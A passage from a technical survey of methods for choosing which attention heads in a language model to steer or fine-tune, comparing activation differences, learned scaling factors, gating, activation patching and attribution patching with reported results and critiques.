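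Comparing projected norms across layers is also risky. The norm of the residual stream usually grows as layers add to it, and later components normalize the stream before using it, so the same difference tends to have less effect when the stream's norm is already large. One could divide by the stream's norm at that layer, but this still wouldn't account for g.

In pruning research, *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that under idealized conditions the damage from removing a head is proportional to the average squared norm of its output. The general formula involves the gradient and curvature of the loss for every output entry, so the squared norm alone gives the right ranking only if the gradient terms vanish and the curvature is the same for every entry of every head. Rescaling a head's output by c without changing the model's behavior divides its curvature by c², so the equal-curvature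 assumption can hold for one model and fail for another that behaves identically. The raw norm of an activation difference needs a similarly strong assumption to predict the effect of steering.

### SADI and using differences only to choose locations

The basic recipe uses the activation difference d to choose both where to edit and in which direction. *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors* (Wang, Yang and Peng, 2025) separates these two choices. Its method, SADI, computes activation differences from contrasting pairs and turns them into a binary mask, which is 1 for the elements to edit and 0 for all others. The elements can be attention heads, parts of the residual stream or individual neurons.

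While the model runs, SADI builds a new steering vector from the activations of the current input. In outline, the edit is

z ← z + α(b ⊙ z)

where b is the mask and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The marked activations grow by a factor of 1 + α and the rest stay as they are. Wang and colleagues' objection to a fixed vector is that it can point away from the direction suited to a particular input, and so make the model's answer worse.

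When the intervention scales a head's output instead of adding d to it, d only determines the mask, so noise in d cannot corrupt the direction of the edit. But scaling amplifies whatever the head is already computing. If the output is on the "false" side for some input, scaling it up pushes it further that way, whereas adding d would push it toward "true".

The rescaling problem affects a mask based on raw differences but not the edit itself, since multiplying a head's output by 1 + α multiplies its contribution to the residual stream by the same factor in any units. Comparing SADI with a fixed vector applied to other heads can't show how good the mask is, because both the location and the kind of edit change. The relevant baseline is the same scaling applied to a random mask of the same size.

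### The test against random heads

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* directly compares heads chosen by activation difference with random heads. The researchers trained a four-layer model with 3 million parameters, far smaller than the others discussed here, from scratch on an arithmetic puzzle. The model must combine some of six given numbers to reach a target, and it writes an explicit backtracking step when it abandons a line of search. At every step, one can work out exactly whether the target is still reachable.

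The researchers computed the mean activation difference between correct and incorrect reasoning at each head, then ranked heads by "CAA separation". CAA stands for contrastive activation addition, a common name for steering with mean differences. The paper gives no formula for CAA separation, so it is unclear whether the score is a raw or a normalized difference.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* compares steering the top-ranked heads with steering random ones on 512 problems, for several head counts. It measures whether the next step leaves the target reachable and whether the final answer is correct. Neither set of heads consistently improved the results, and the top-ranked heads did not consistently outperform the random ones. There was plenty of room for improvement, since the model gets about 29% of its answers wrong without steering.

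This result is hard to interpret because the directions hardly worked. In a related experiment on 256 problems, mean-difference edits to heads corrected 5 final answers and made 4 correct ones wrong. To pass a two-sided sign test at the 5% level, at least eight of these nine changes would have to go in the same direction. Even vectors trained to make the correct answer more likely corrected only 5 answers and made 3 wrong. Reversing the mean-difference vector should have reversed any benefit, but neither sign was consistently better.

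If no available edit improves the answers, even a perfect ranking would look no better than random choice. The null result is therefore weak evidence against using activation differences to choose heads for an edit that does work. It is better evidence against the idea that a clear difference makes a head a good place to steer. Mean-difference directions were more stable across reasoning steps at attention heads than elsewhere in the model, and steering changed the length of the reasoning and how often the model backtracked, but it didn't reliably improve the answers.

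Two details of the setup weaken the comparison further. With only 22 heads available, a random set shares many heads with the ranked set. Two sets of eight would share about three of their eight heads on average, whereas two sets of 48 from a model with 1,024 heads would share only about two of 48. The researchers also scaled every steering vector to unit length. This brings back the problem of arbitrary units, because a unit step at a head with large value weights and a small W_h adds less to the residual stream than a unit step at an equivalent head with small value weights and a large W_h. They tuned the overall strength separately for each set, but this can't correct the relative strengths of heads within a set.

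Tests where steering clearly works are more informative. In one by Dutta and colleagues, steering random heads left accuracy within a third of a point of the unsteered baseline. But their ranking combines the activation difference with an output term, so the advantage of the selected heads can't be attributed to the difference alone.

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports a less favorable result for activation differences on TruthfulQA. It compares steering the heads whose mean differences best separated the two classes with steering the heads that had the highest "risk scores", which measure how liable steering is to divert a head's attention to the wrong tokens. Steering the high-risk heads changed the model's behavior more but also damaged general performance more. These edits changed the heads' query vectors, which help determine where a head attends. Adding d to z doesn't change the edited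 head's attention weights, so the high-risk heads may not have this advantage there.

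## Ranking heads by learned scaling factors

Learned scaling factors take account of how later layers respond to a head's output, which probe accuracy and activation differences do not. The method multiplies every head's output by adjustable factors, trains only those factors until the model does better at the task, and selects the heads whose factors changed the most. Gradient descent adjusts each factor according to how it affects the model's answers, so the factors for a head that later layers ignore should barely change, however accurate the head's probe is.

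Training adjusts all the heads' scaling factors at once, so if rescaling one head has already corrected an error, there is less to gain from rescaling another head that would correct the same error. Probes and mean differences don't account for this overlap because they score each head separately.

### How LoFiT selects heads

Yin and colleagues built their method, LoFiT (short for localized fine-tuning), around this ranking:

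1. Give every head a vector A with as many entries as z, starting close to zero, and replace z with (1 + A) ⊙ z at every token.
2. Freeze the model's weights and train all the A vectors together on the task, minimizing the task loss plus λ Σ|Aⱼ|, where the sum runs over every entry of every A and λ sets the strength of the penalty.
3. Score each head by ‖A‖ and keep the K heads with the highest scores.
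4. Discard the scalings. At each selected head, train an offset vector v on the same data, so that z becomes z + v.

On Llama 2-7B, the scaling stage trains 131,072 factors, one for each of the 128 entries in each of the 1,024 heads. The final model includes none of these factors.

The term λ Σ|Aⱼ| is an L1 penalty, which pulls every factor toward zero with the same force, however small the factor is. A factor moves away from zero only if changing it reduces the task loss at a rate greater than λ. Factors that would help only slightly therefore stay near zero, which makes the top-ranked heads easier to separate from the rest.

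A factor of 0.2 strengthens an entry by 20% and a factor of −0.2 weakens it by 20%, but both add the same amount to ‖A‖. A head with a high score may therefore either help with the task or interfere with it.

### Why scalings might select better than offsets

Yin and colleagues use learned scalings to select heads, then discard the scalings and train offsets at those heads. They also tried training offsets at every head from the start and keeping the heads with the largest ‖v‖, but this selected worse heads. They conjecture that scalings are less prone to overfitting because a scaling can only amplify or suppress what a head already computes. For example, an entry that is always zero stays zero whatever its factor. An offset can write anything into the residual stream at any head, so with a few hundred training examples the largest offsets may end up at heads that have little to do with the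 task.

Ranking by ‖v‖, the norm of the offset, also depends on the units of z. If a change of units makes z c times larger, the offset must be c times larger to have the same effect. Ranking by the raw norm of an activation difference has the same weakness. The change doesn't alter the effect of a given A, since (1 + A) ⊙ cz = c((1 + A) ⊙ z). This holds even if each entry of z has its own c, but not if the change of units mixes entries together.

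Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, object that LoFiT selects heads using scalings but then edits them with offsets. A head that benefits from scaling may not benefit from an offset. When they tested the two kinds of edit separately, offsets improved performance more than scalings did. This supports LoFiT's use of offsets in the final model, but it doesn't show which kind of edit ranks heads better.

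### The comparison of selection rules

Yin and colleagues tested the ranking by training offsets on heads selected by several rules. They used TruthfulQA, MQuAKE and CLUTRR. The version of MQuAKE they used prompts the model to imagine a changed fact and answer a question that depends on it. In CLUTRR, the model reads a short story and works out how two characters are related. They edited about 3% of the heads in each model and averaged results over two random seeds. For the "best layer" rule, they trained one probe per layer on the outputs of all its heads together and edited heads in the layer with the most accurate probe. Scores are percentages of correct answers, measured by MC1 for TruthfulQA.

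| Model and task | Scaling factors | Probe accuracy | Offset size | Best layer | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, TruthfulQA | 60.5 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 | 55.2 |
| Gemma-7B, MQuAKE | 69.4 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 71.2 | 65.2 |
| Gemma-7B, CLUTRR | 86.7 | 84.8 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama 2-7B, TruthfulQA | 58.1 | 57.1 | 52.3 | 52.6 | 46.6 |
| Llama 2-7B, MQuAKE | 73.4 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 71.9 |
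| Llama 2-7B, CLUTRR | 89.7 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.0 |
| Llama 2-13B, TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 56.5 | 40.1 | 31.5 | 54.3 |
| Llama 2-13B, MQuAKE | 76.2 | 74.6 | 71.1 | 74.1 | 67.1 |
| Llama 2-13B, CLUTRR | 89.7 | 87.6 | 90.9 | 85.6 | 90.7 |
| Mean | 73.4 | 71.9 | 69.9 | 67.2 | 69.4 |

Ranking heads by scaling factor gives the highest mean, but it is the sole best rule in only five of the nine settings, and in one of those it wins by 0.2 points. It ties with ranking by offset size in a sixth setting. On CLUTRR, random heads beat probe-selected heads in all three models and also beat scaling-selected heads in Llama 2-13B.

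Choosing heads by scaling factors beats choosing them at random by an average of 6.4 points on TruthfulQA and 4.9 on MQuAKE, but only 0.5 on CLUTRR. Most of the improvement over the unedited models doesn't depend on the ranking. The unedited models average 38.5% across the nine settings, and training offsets on random heads achieves about 89% of the gain over that baseline that LoFiT gets with its selected heads. Wang and Veitch's results with random heads support the same conclusion.

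The table only partly supports the conjecture about overfitting. Scaling-selected heads beat offset-selected heads by 3.5 points on average, but more than half of that gap comes from TruthfulQA on Llama 2-13B, where offset selection fell to 40.1%, far below random choice. Without that setting, the gap is 1.8 points, and offset selection is ahead in two of the remaining eight settings. Overfitting would likely cause occasional bad failures like this one, but a single bad result could have other causes, such as a poor learning rate.

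A second experiment is better evidence that the choice of heads can matter. Yin and colleagues ranked heads by scaling factors on one task, then trained offsets at those heads on another. On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, heads selected for the same task did significantly better in all three models. Using heads selected for the wrong task lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by as much as 10 points, and on Llama 2-13B accuracy could fall below the score for random heads. The same rule selected all of the task-ranked heads, so a tendency to favor heads that are easy to train can't explain the difference. On CLUTRR, task-specific heads were again unnecessary. Yin and colleagues suggest that this task may be easy enough for a model to learn with almost any set of heads.

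### What a gap of 1.5 points can support

Ranking heads by scaling factors scores 1.5 points higher on average than ranking them by probe accuracy. The standard error of a single score is also about 1.5 points, both on CLUTRR (450 test questions, 88% accuracy) and on MQuAKE (864 questions, 73% accuracy). Comparing two rules on the same questions cancels some of this error, but a difference of a point or two in one row of the table is still weak evidence.

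The consistency across rows is stronger evidence. Ranking by scaling factors beats ranking by probe accuracy in eight of the nine settings. If the two rules were equally good and the settings were independent, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 4% of the time. But the settings aren't independent, because the three models answer the same questions, so a quirk of one test set can affect all three results. Two seeds are also too few to measure how much the results vary between training runs, and the published averages don't include any measure of that variation.

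The comparison may also favor scaling factors slightly, because Yin and colleagues tuned the penalty and learning rate of the scaling stage for each model and task, whereas ranking by a linear probe leaves little to tune. REAL's heads, in turn, beat scaling-selected heads in LoFiT by about the same margin on TruthfulQA. A different test set or a little more tuning could plausibly change the order of these three rules.

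Scaling factors probably select slightly better heads than linear probes do for trained offsets in models of this size, but the gap is too small to predict which method will do better on a new task. The 3.9-point advantage over random heads is better supported, although it comes almost entirely from two of the three tasks. The random baseline is also fairly strong. It draws heads uniformly from the whole model, which Yin and colleagues found worked better than drawing the same number from each layer or drawing more from important layers.

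### Gates, from pruning to editing

Researchers trained multipliers on heads before steering existed. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used them to remove heads from translation models. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and added a penalty of λ times the expected number of open gates. On English–Russian translation, they could remove 38 of the encoder's 48 heads, which lowered BLEU by 0.15 points. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations on a scale of 0 to 100.

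Penalizing the number of open gates affects duplicate heads differently from an L1 penalty. Suppose two heads have the same effect and the task requires a total change of 0.4. The L1 penalty is the same whether one factor is 0.4 or both are 0.2, so both heads may get middling scores. The gate penalty is twice as large when both heads are kept as when only one is, so training tends to close one of the gates.

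Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder's weights while the gates closed, and some functions moved to other heads. For example, heads that had attended to neighboring words began to track grammatical relations as well. The heads that remain after such a procedure are therefore not necessarily the ones that performed those functions in the original model. LoFiT avoids this problem by freezing the weights.

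With this penalty, λ controls only indirectly how many heads remain. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (2021) introduced gates that keep exactly K heads, which is more convenient for steering. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses trained masks of exactly 32 heads. Its "gate-on" and "gate-off" masks were trained independently, yet they share 16 to 18 heads in each of three models, compared with about one for two random sets.

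Lai and colleagues use gates to answer their own objection to LoFiT. Their method, JoLA, trains the selection and the edit together:

z ← (1 + g_m m) ⊙ z + g_a a

Here m is a scaling vector, a is an offset, and g_m and g_a are their respective gates. Closing both gates leaves the head unedited, whereas closing a gate in a pruning method removes the head. All the gates start open, and a penalty on open gates gradually closes those that contribute little.

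With 200 training examples per task, JoLA raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight commonsense tests from 53.7% to 70.6%, compared with 56.2% for LoFiT. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, JoLA raised accuracy from 40.0% to 47.0%, while LoFiT lowered it to 27.8%. These gaps are much larger than any between selection rules in Yin and colleagues' table, but they don't measure selection alone, because JoLA also applies a different edit. Lai and colleagues averaged each method's results over five hyperparameter settings, which lowers the scores of methods that need careful tuning. This may explain part of LoFiT's low scores, though needing careful tuning is also a disadvantage with only 200 examples.

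JoLA performed worse when its gates were removed and it edited every head. Its gates also outperformed three selection methods from the pruning literature, including differentiable subset pruning, particularly when data were scarce. Lai and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients, which can cause a method that repeatedly picks the top K heads to settle on the wrong ones.

### Causal Head Gating

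A gate near 1 may mean that the head is necessary for the task, or that it is irrelevant and closing its gate would not have lowered the training loss. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two cases by pushing every gate in both directions and checking which ones resist.

They freeze the model and give each head one gate g between 0 and 1, so that z becomes gz. They then minimize

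−Σ log P(y | x, gates) − λ Σ logit(g)

where y is the target text for prompt x, and logit(g) = log(g/(1 − g)), which they clip so that this term never overwhelms the first. They fit the gates three times:

1. With λ = 0, so that only the task matters. This gives the other two fits a common starting point.
2. With λ > 0, which pushes every gate toward 1. Call the result g⁺.
3. With λ < 0, which pushes every gate toward 0. Call the result g⁻.

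A helpful head's gate stays open even under pressure to close, a harmful head's gate stays closed even under pressure to open, and an irrelevant head's gate moves whichever way it is pushed.

| Role of the head | g⁺ | g⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful ("facilitating") | High | High | g⁻ |
| Harmful ("interfering") | Low | Low | 1 − g⁺ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | g⁺(1 − g⁻) |

For example, a head with g⁺ = 0.95 and g⁻ = 0.05 has an irrelevance score of 0.90 and scores of 0.05 for both helpfulness and harm. LoFiT's ‖A‖ would give helpful and harmful heads similar scores if training rescaled them by similar amounts. Causal Head Gating separates them and needs only one trained number per head.

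Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and checked the scores by switching heads off. Removing the most helpful heads made the target text less probable, removing harmful heads made it more probable, and removing irrelevant heads changed little. On tests of syntax and common sense, 63% and 65% of heads, respectively, had irrelevance scores of at least 0.5, and about a quarter had helpfulness scores that high. On math problems, 53% of heads had helpfulness scores of at least 0.5, so an intervention limited to 3% of heads would leave most of the helpful ones unchanged.

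These results concern which heads the model needs for a task. Nam and colleagues did not test whether helpful heads are also good places to add an offset, and there are two reasons why some may not be. First, a gate can't exceed 1, so learning gates doesn't test whether strengthening a head would help, whereas LoFiT's factors can be positive. Second, a model needs some heads just to write fluent English, and these would count as helpful for almost any behavior. Harmful heads are a more direct target, since closing their gates improves the task score.

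A contrastive version of the method helps separate generally useful heads from those specific to one version of a task. It trains a single set of gates to preserve one version while destroying another, by minimizing the loss on the first minus the loss on the second. Heads that serve both versions should mostly keep their gates open, so the closed gates indicate which heads are specific to one version. Nam and colleagues tested this on six simple word tasks, such as turning singulars into plurals, and presented each through either ten examples or a written instruction. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth. When the gates preserved learning from examples and suppressed instruction-following, accuracy on singular-to-plural fell from 98% to 0% with instructions but only to 92% with examples. The separation was less clean in the opposite direction, where accuracy fell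 to 0% with examples but also to 21% with instructions.

### What the score depends on

All these methods need target text and a training run. For TruthfulQA, LoFiT's scaling stage goes through 326 training questions five times, with a forward and a backward pass each time, whereas ranking by probe accuracy takes one forward pass per example. A single GPU is enough for this training. The larger requirement is data that show what the model should write. LoFiT also uses the same examples to select heads and to train the offsets, so misleading patterns in the examples can affect both.

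The scores depend heavily on training settings. Yin and colleagues used penalties from 0.0005 to 0.005, and learning rates in the same range, depending on the model and task. Their optimizer, AdamW, changes each factor by at most roughly the learning rate at each step. For CLUTRR on Llama 2-7B, with about 190 steps at a rate of 0.0005, few factors could change by more than about 0.1. For TruthfulQA on the same model, the corresponding limit was about 1. A head's ‖A‖ is therefore meaningful only relative to the values for other heads from the same run. It also partly reflects how steadily training pushed the head's factors in one direction, which may not match how much rescaling the head would help.

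The scaling factors start from small random values, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Yin and colleagues report that this works reliably across random seeds. The roles that Causal Head Gating assigns to heads vary more from run to run, and Nam and colleagues recommend fitting the gates several times.

The training objective determines what the ranking measures. For MQuAKE and CLUTRR, Yin and colleagues trained the scalings to make the correct answer more probable. For TruthfulQA, they used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, because Li and colleagues had found ordinary fine-tuning ineffective there. A head that makes true and false answers equally more fluent may score highly under the first objective but gains little under preference optimization. Zhan and colleagues argue that rankings learned this way "may lack robustness and generalizability",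 and changing the objective is one obvious way the rankings could change.

Learned scaling factors require target answers and training code, so they are a natural choice for trained edits, which already use both. They are harder to justify for a fixed edit, whose main advantage is that it needs neither. Yin and colleagues' comparison also used only trained offsets, so it provides no evidence that scaling factors would select better heads for a mean-difference vector.

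## Ranking heads by patching, ablation and gradient estimates

The direct way to test whether a head affects a behavior is to change its output and see whether the behavior changes. Probe accuracy and activation differences don't involve this test, and learned scaling factors involve it only indirectly. Patching and ablation replace one head's output at a time, with the weights fixed, and rank heads by how much the model's answer changes.

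A head that later layers ignore gets a patching score near zero, however accurate its probe is. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report that when they edited only a few heads, choosing them by patching score steered the model better than choosing them by probe accuracy.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) steered how a model handles conflicting instructions, using heads ranked by how strongly their outputs feed directly into the scores for the next token. Steering a random half of the heads worked substantially worse in every setting than steering the chosen heads, and made the model's output collapse about 17 times as often. Steering only the heads that the ranking had rejected was worse still, and in some settings worse than not steering at all.

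### Three ways to replace a head's output

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues start from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. For example, one prompt tells the model to respond in prose, the other tells it to respond in verse, and both then ask what truth is. The model's own answers to the two prompts are the original response and the contrasting response. The outcome is

m = log P(contrasting response | original prompt) − log P(original response | original prompt)

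On the prose prompt, m is normally well below zero, because the model prefers its prose answer. Three interventions test whether a head can change this:

- Activation patching: m(z ← z_contrast) − m
- Knockout: m(z ← 0) − m
- Mean ablation: m(z ← z̄) − m

The first term is the outcome after replacing one head's output, z_contrast is that head's output on the contrasting prompt, and z̄ is its average output over a reference set of inputs. The head's score is the average over all pairs. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues leave out the final "− m", which doesn't affect the ranking because m is the same for every head.

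If replacing a head's output damages the model's grammar, both responses become less probable, and subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels much of this drop. Heads that merely keep the text fluent are therefore less of a problem here than for Causal Head Gating. However, a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so pairs with long responses can dominate the average unless one divides by length.

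Knockout and mean ablation differ most for heads that write nearly the same vector on every input. Later layers may depend on that vector, so removing it by knockout can give the head a high score even if the head has nothing to do with verse or prose. Mean ablation leaves the vector in place, and activation patching also avoids the problem. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, notes a common argument that patching sets a head only to values it would take on a real input.

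### Whether a head can carry the change, and whether the model needs it

Activation patching tests whether changing a head's activation can shift the model from one response to the other, while knockout tests whether the model can still produce the response without the head. The two methods can give completely different results.

Patching and ablation can each miss heads that the other finds. Suppose a model writes verse whenever either of two heads signals that the user wants verse. Patching either head on a prose prompt produces verse, so both get high scores. But ablating either head on a verse prompt changes nothing, because the other still sends the signal. If the model instead needs both signals, patching one head does nothing, while ablating either one stops the verse.

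Steering usually tries to add a signal, so patching matches it more closely than knockout does. Knockout has another drawback in Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' setup because they run it on the original prompt. A head that signals verse may produce little output when the prompt asks for prose, so setting that output to zero has little effect. The heads with the highest knockout scores are those the model needs in order to prefer prose.

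Knockout also underrates heads that other heads can replace. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed each of the 96 self-attention heads in a translation model's encoder, one at a time. Removing a head changed the BLEU score significantly in only 8 cases, and in 4 of those the score improved. In most layers, keeping just one head out of 16 barely affected the translations, although in one layer it lowered the BLEU score by more than 13 points.

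Several heads sometimes do the same job, and later parts of the model can also compensate by changing their output when an earlier signal disappears. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that such compensation also affects activation patching. A head may contribute a lot directly to the output and still get a low score if later components offset the change. A low score can therefore mean either that the model doesn't use the head or that other components can make up for its loss.

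### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching without running it for each head. Treat m as a function of one head's output z. The first-order Taylor expansion around the value on the original prompt is

m(z_contrast) ≈ m(z_orig) + (z_contrast − z_orig) · ∇m

where ∇m is the gradient of m with respect to z on the original prompt. Subtracting m(z_orig) gives the estimated patching effect:

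(z_contrast − z_orig) · ∇m

For a head patched at several tokens, the estimate is the sum of this product over those tokens. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues print the difference in the opposite order, as z_orig − z_contrast. Used as printed, the formula would reverse the ranking and select the heads that push hardest against the contrasting response. The order is probably a misprint, since they report that the estimate performed about as well as exact patching.

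By the chain rule, the estimate also equals g · W_h(z_contrast − z_orig), where g is the gradient at the residual stream. It therefore includes both W_h and g, which probe accuracy leaves out. It also doesn't depend on the units of z, because multiplying z by c divides the gradient with respect to z by c.

The reduction in computation is large. The table below gives the number of passes needed to rank 1,024 heads with 50 pairs, the number of pairs that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used. It counts scoring both responses as one pass.

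| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 51,250 | 0 |
| Knockout | 51,200 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 51,200, plus one per reference input | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 100 | 50 |

Activation patching takes 1,024 × 50 patched passes, plus 50 to record the outputs on the contrasting prompts. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, attribution patching needs about 250 times less computation. The number of passes it needs also stays the same however many heads the model has. Activation patching is still feasible for whole heads, but not for much smaller units. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a single 1,024-token prompt in a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test.

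Gradient scores for heads are older than this method. Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a factor ξ, normally equal to 1, and asked how sensitive the loss L is to ξ. The answer is z · ∂L/∂z, and their score is the average of its absolute value:

I_h = mean of |z · ∂L/∂z|

Setting z_contrast to zero in the attribution formula gives the same quantity with a minus sign, so their score is the absolute value of a gradient estimate of knockout. They found the absolute value crucial, because otherwise large positive and negative values from different examples cancel. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) takes the absolute value for the same reason. It also combines the score with a measure of how widely each head spreads its attention, because heads with very different attention patterns can get the same gradient score.

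Ignoring the sign of a head's effect makes sense for pruning, where any large effect is a reason to keep the head, but is more questionable for steering. A head whose patch pushes the output toward verse on half the prompts and toward prose on the other half would score highly, but there may be no consistent direction for a fixed steering vector.

### Where the gradient estimate fails

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but patching often makes a large one. Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which the gradient estimate can miss an important component almost entirely.

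Gradient estimates can understate the effect of a patch when attention is saturated. When only one key changes, the attention weight on that token is a sigmoid function of its score. Suppose the score is 6 on the original prompt and −2 on the contrasting one. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the sigmoid is almost flat at 6, so the gradient there predicts a drop of only 0.02, about 44 times too small.

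Cancellation can also distort an estimate of a head's effect. A head can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% makes it −0.99, which reduces the estimated total to 0.01.

Kramár and colleagues propose an improved method, AtP\*, that addresses both saturation and cancellation. For saturation, it recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only from that point on. This takes less computation than two forward passes. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect stops it from cancelling the direct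 effect. In a 32-layer model, the simple version needs 32 backward passes per pair, or 1,600 for 50 pairs, which is still far fewer passes than exact patching requires.

Neither repair helps much with ranking head outputs over a set of prompts. The first applies to queries and keys, whereas z first passes through the linear map W_h. Saturated attention in later layers can still hide the effect of z, and the repair doesn't correct for that. The second corrects for cancellation, which tends to depend on the particular prompt, so averaging over many prompts already reduces it. When many prompt pairs are available, Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for activations that don't feed directly into a nonlinearity.

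Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report that the gradient estimate tracks exact patching less well in the first and last layers. The weaker agreement is easy to explain in the first layer, since a change there passes through every later nonlinearity, but harder to explain in the last, because little of the network comes after it.

More recent measurements suggest that the errors are substantial even for heads. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimate with exact patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average error for the five most influential heads was about 20% of the range of true effects on two simple tasks and 53% on factual recall. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between estimated and true effects ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, so the two rankings ordered roughly 68% to 86% of head pairs the same way.

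Errors like these can exclude an important head from a top-K list. In GPT-2, one head known to detect repeated words had the 7th-largest true effect on a name-completion task. The gradient estimate of its effect was too small by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so a list of the top 20 heads would have left it out.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to curvature in the network after the patched component. Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ = z_contrast − z_orig and H is the matrix of second derivatives of m with respect to z. On Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the error from 19.8% to 8.4% on name completion but only from 53.2% to 50.5% on factual recall. On one task with the small model Pythia-410M, it more than doubled the error. By their count, the correction takes two backward passes per head and prompt, while exact patching takes one forward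 pass, so there is little reason to use the correction instead of patching to get an accurate score for a particular head.

Using more prompts doesn't solve the problem. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the estimate tends to be wrong about a given component in the same way from one prompt to the next, so the errors don't average out. They therefore patched the heads of two Qwen models exactly on a few prompts and used the errors they measured to correct the average estimates for other prompts. On factual completion, this removed 75% to 79% of the error. They project that the correction makes up for its extra computation within a few thousand prompts, so it is of little use with only 50 pairs.

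Kramár and colleagues recommend a sensible compromise for head selection, which is to rank heads by gradient estimate and then patch the top candidates exactly. Patching 200 heads on 50 pairs takes 10,000 passes, about a fifth of a full sweep. Exact patching removes heads whose gradient estimates were too high, but it can't recover an important head left off the shortlist, so the shortlist should be several times longer than K. Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the remaining components and use the results to put an upper limit on the largest effect among them.

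### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues compare methods for finding the parts of a model that produce a behavior. Each method scores either nodes (such as heads) or edges (the connections between them). The test keeps the top-scoring part C of the model N, replaces the outputs of everything else with their values on a contrasting input, and computes

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

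Here m is the gap in logits (raw output scores) between the original prompt's correct answer and the contrasting prompt's correct answer, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. When f is 1, the kept part gives the same logit gap as the full model. The benchmark measures f when 0.1% to 100% of the model is kept and reports its average distance from 1, so lower scores are better.

Some methods use integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Others use gradient descent to learn a mask over edges, much like the gates in pruning research. In the name task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

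| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Names, Llama-3.1 8B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching, edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, edges | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
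| Learned mask, edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – |
| Attribution patching, nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients, nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Integrated gradients on edges did best on average. The learned mask was competitive in the small models, but Mueller and colleagues could not run it on the larger ones because it needed too much memory. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient in the benchmark's two best attribution methods with a different rule for passing importance backward through the network, and reports that this also works well for edges in Llama 3.1.

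The results for nodes are more relevant to choosing heads, but they are much weaker. On hard science questions, node scores did barely better than random edges. Part of the gap comes from how the benchmark counts size, since keeping a head means keeping all its outgoing connections. For nodes, integrated gradients did better than plain attribution patching in 10 of 11 model-task combinations, so the few extra passes they require seem worthwhile.

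More accurate scores for single heads don't guarantee a better set of heads. Exact patching performed best on GPT-2, but on Qwen it did far worse than its approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples because it is slow, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many components change together. Similarly, Michel and colleagues found in 2019 that removing heads in order of gradient score preserved performance better than removing them in order of measured individual effect.

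This benchmark tests whether the selected parts can reproduce a behavior the model already has. Steering uses them to produce a behavior the model would not otherwise show on that prompt, so a method could do well on the benchmark and poorly at steering.

### How the outcome shapes the ranking

A patching score depends on the chosen outcome and contrasting input. In the name task, for instance, the contrasting input can swap the roles of Mary and John or replace one of them with a random name. Swapping the roles finds heads that work out which of the two received the apple. Heads that only notice which names have already appeared can solve the random-name version. Mueller and colleagues conclude that "the metric defines the task" and that the contrasting input does too.

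*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), reprinted in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, changes the outcome deliberately. The researchers wanted a model to explain why it was unsure about a claim, so they looked for heads that affect its uncertainty. Earlier work had ranked heads by their effect on task accuracy. For each of 300 examples X, they computed an uncertainty score u(X), set one head's output to zero, and recomputed the score. The head's rank depends on

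S_h = mean of |u(X with head h zeroed) − u(X)|

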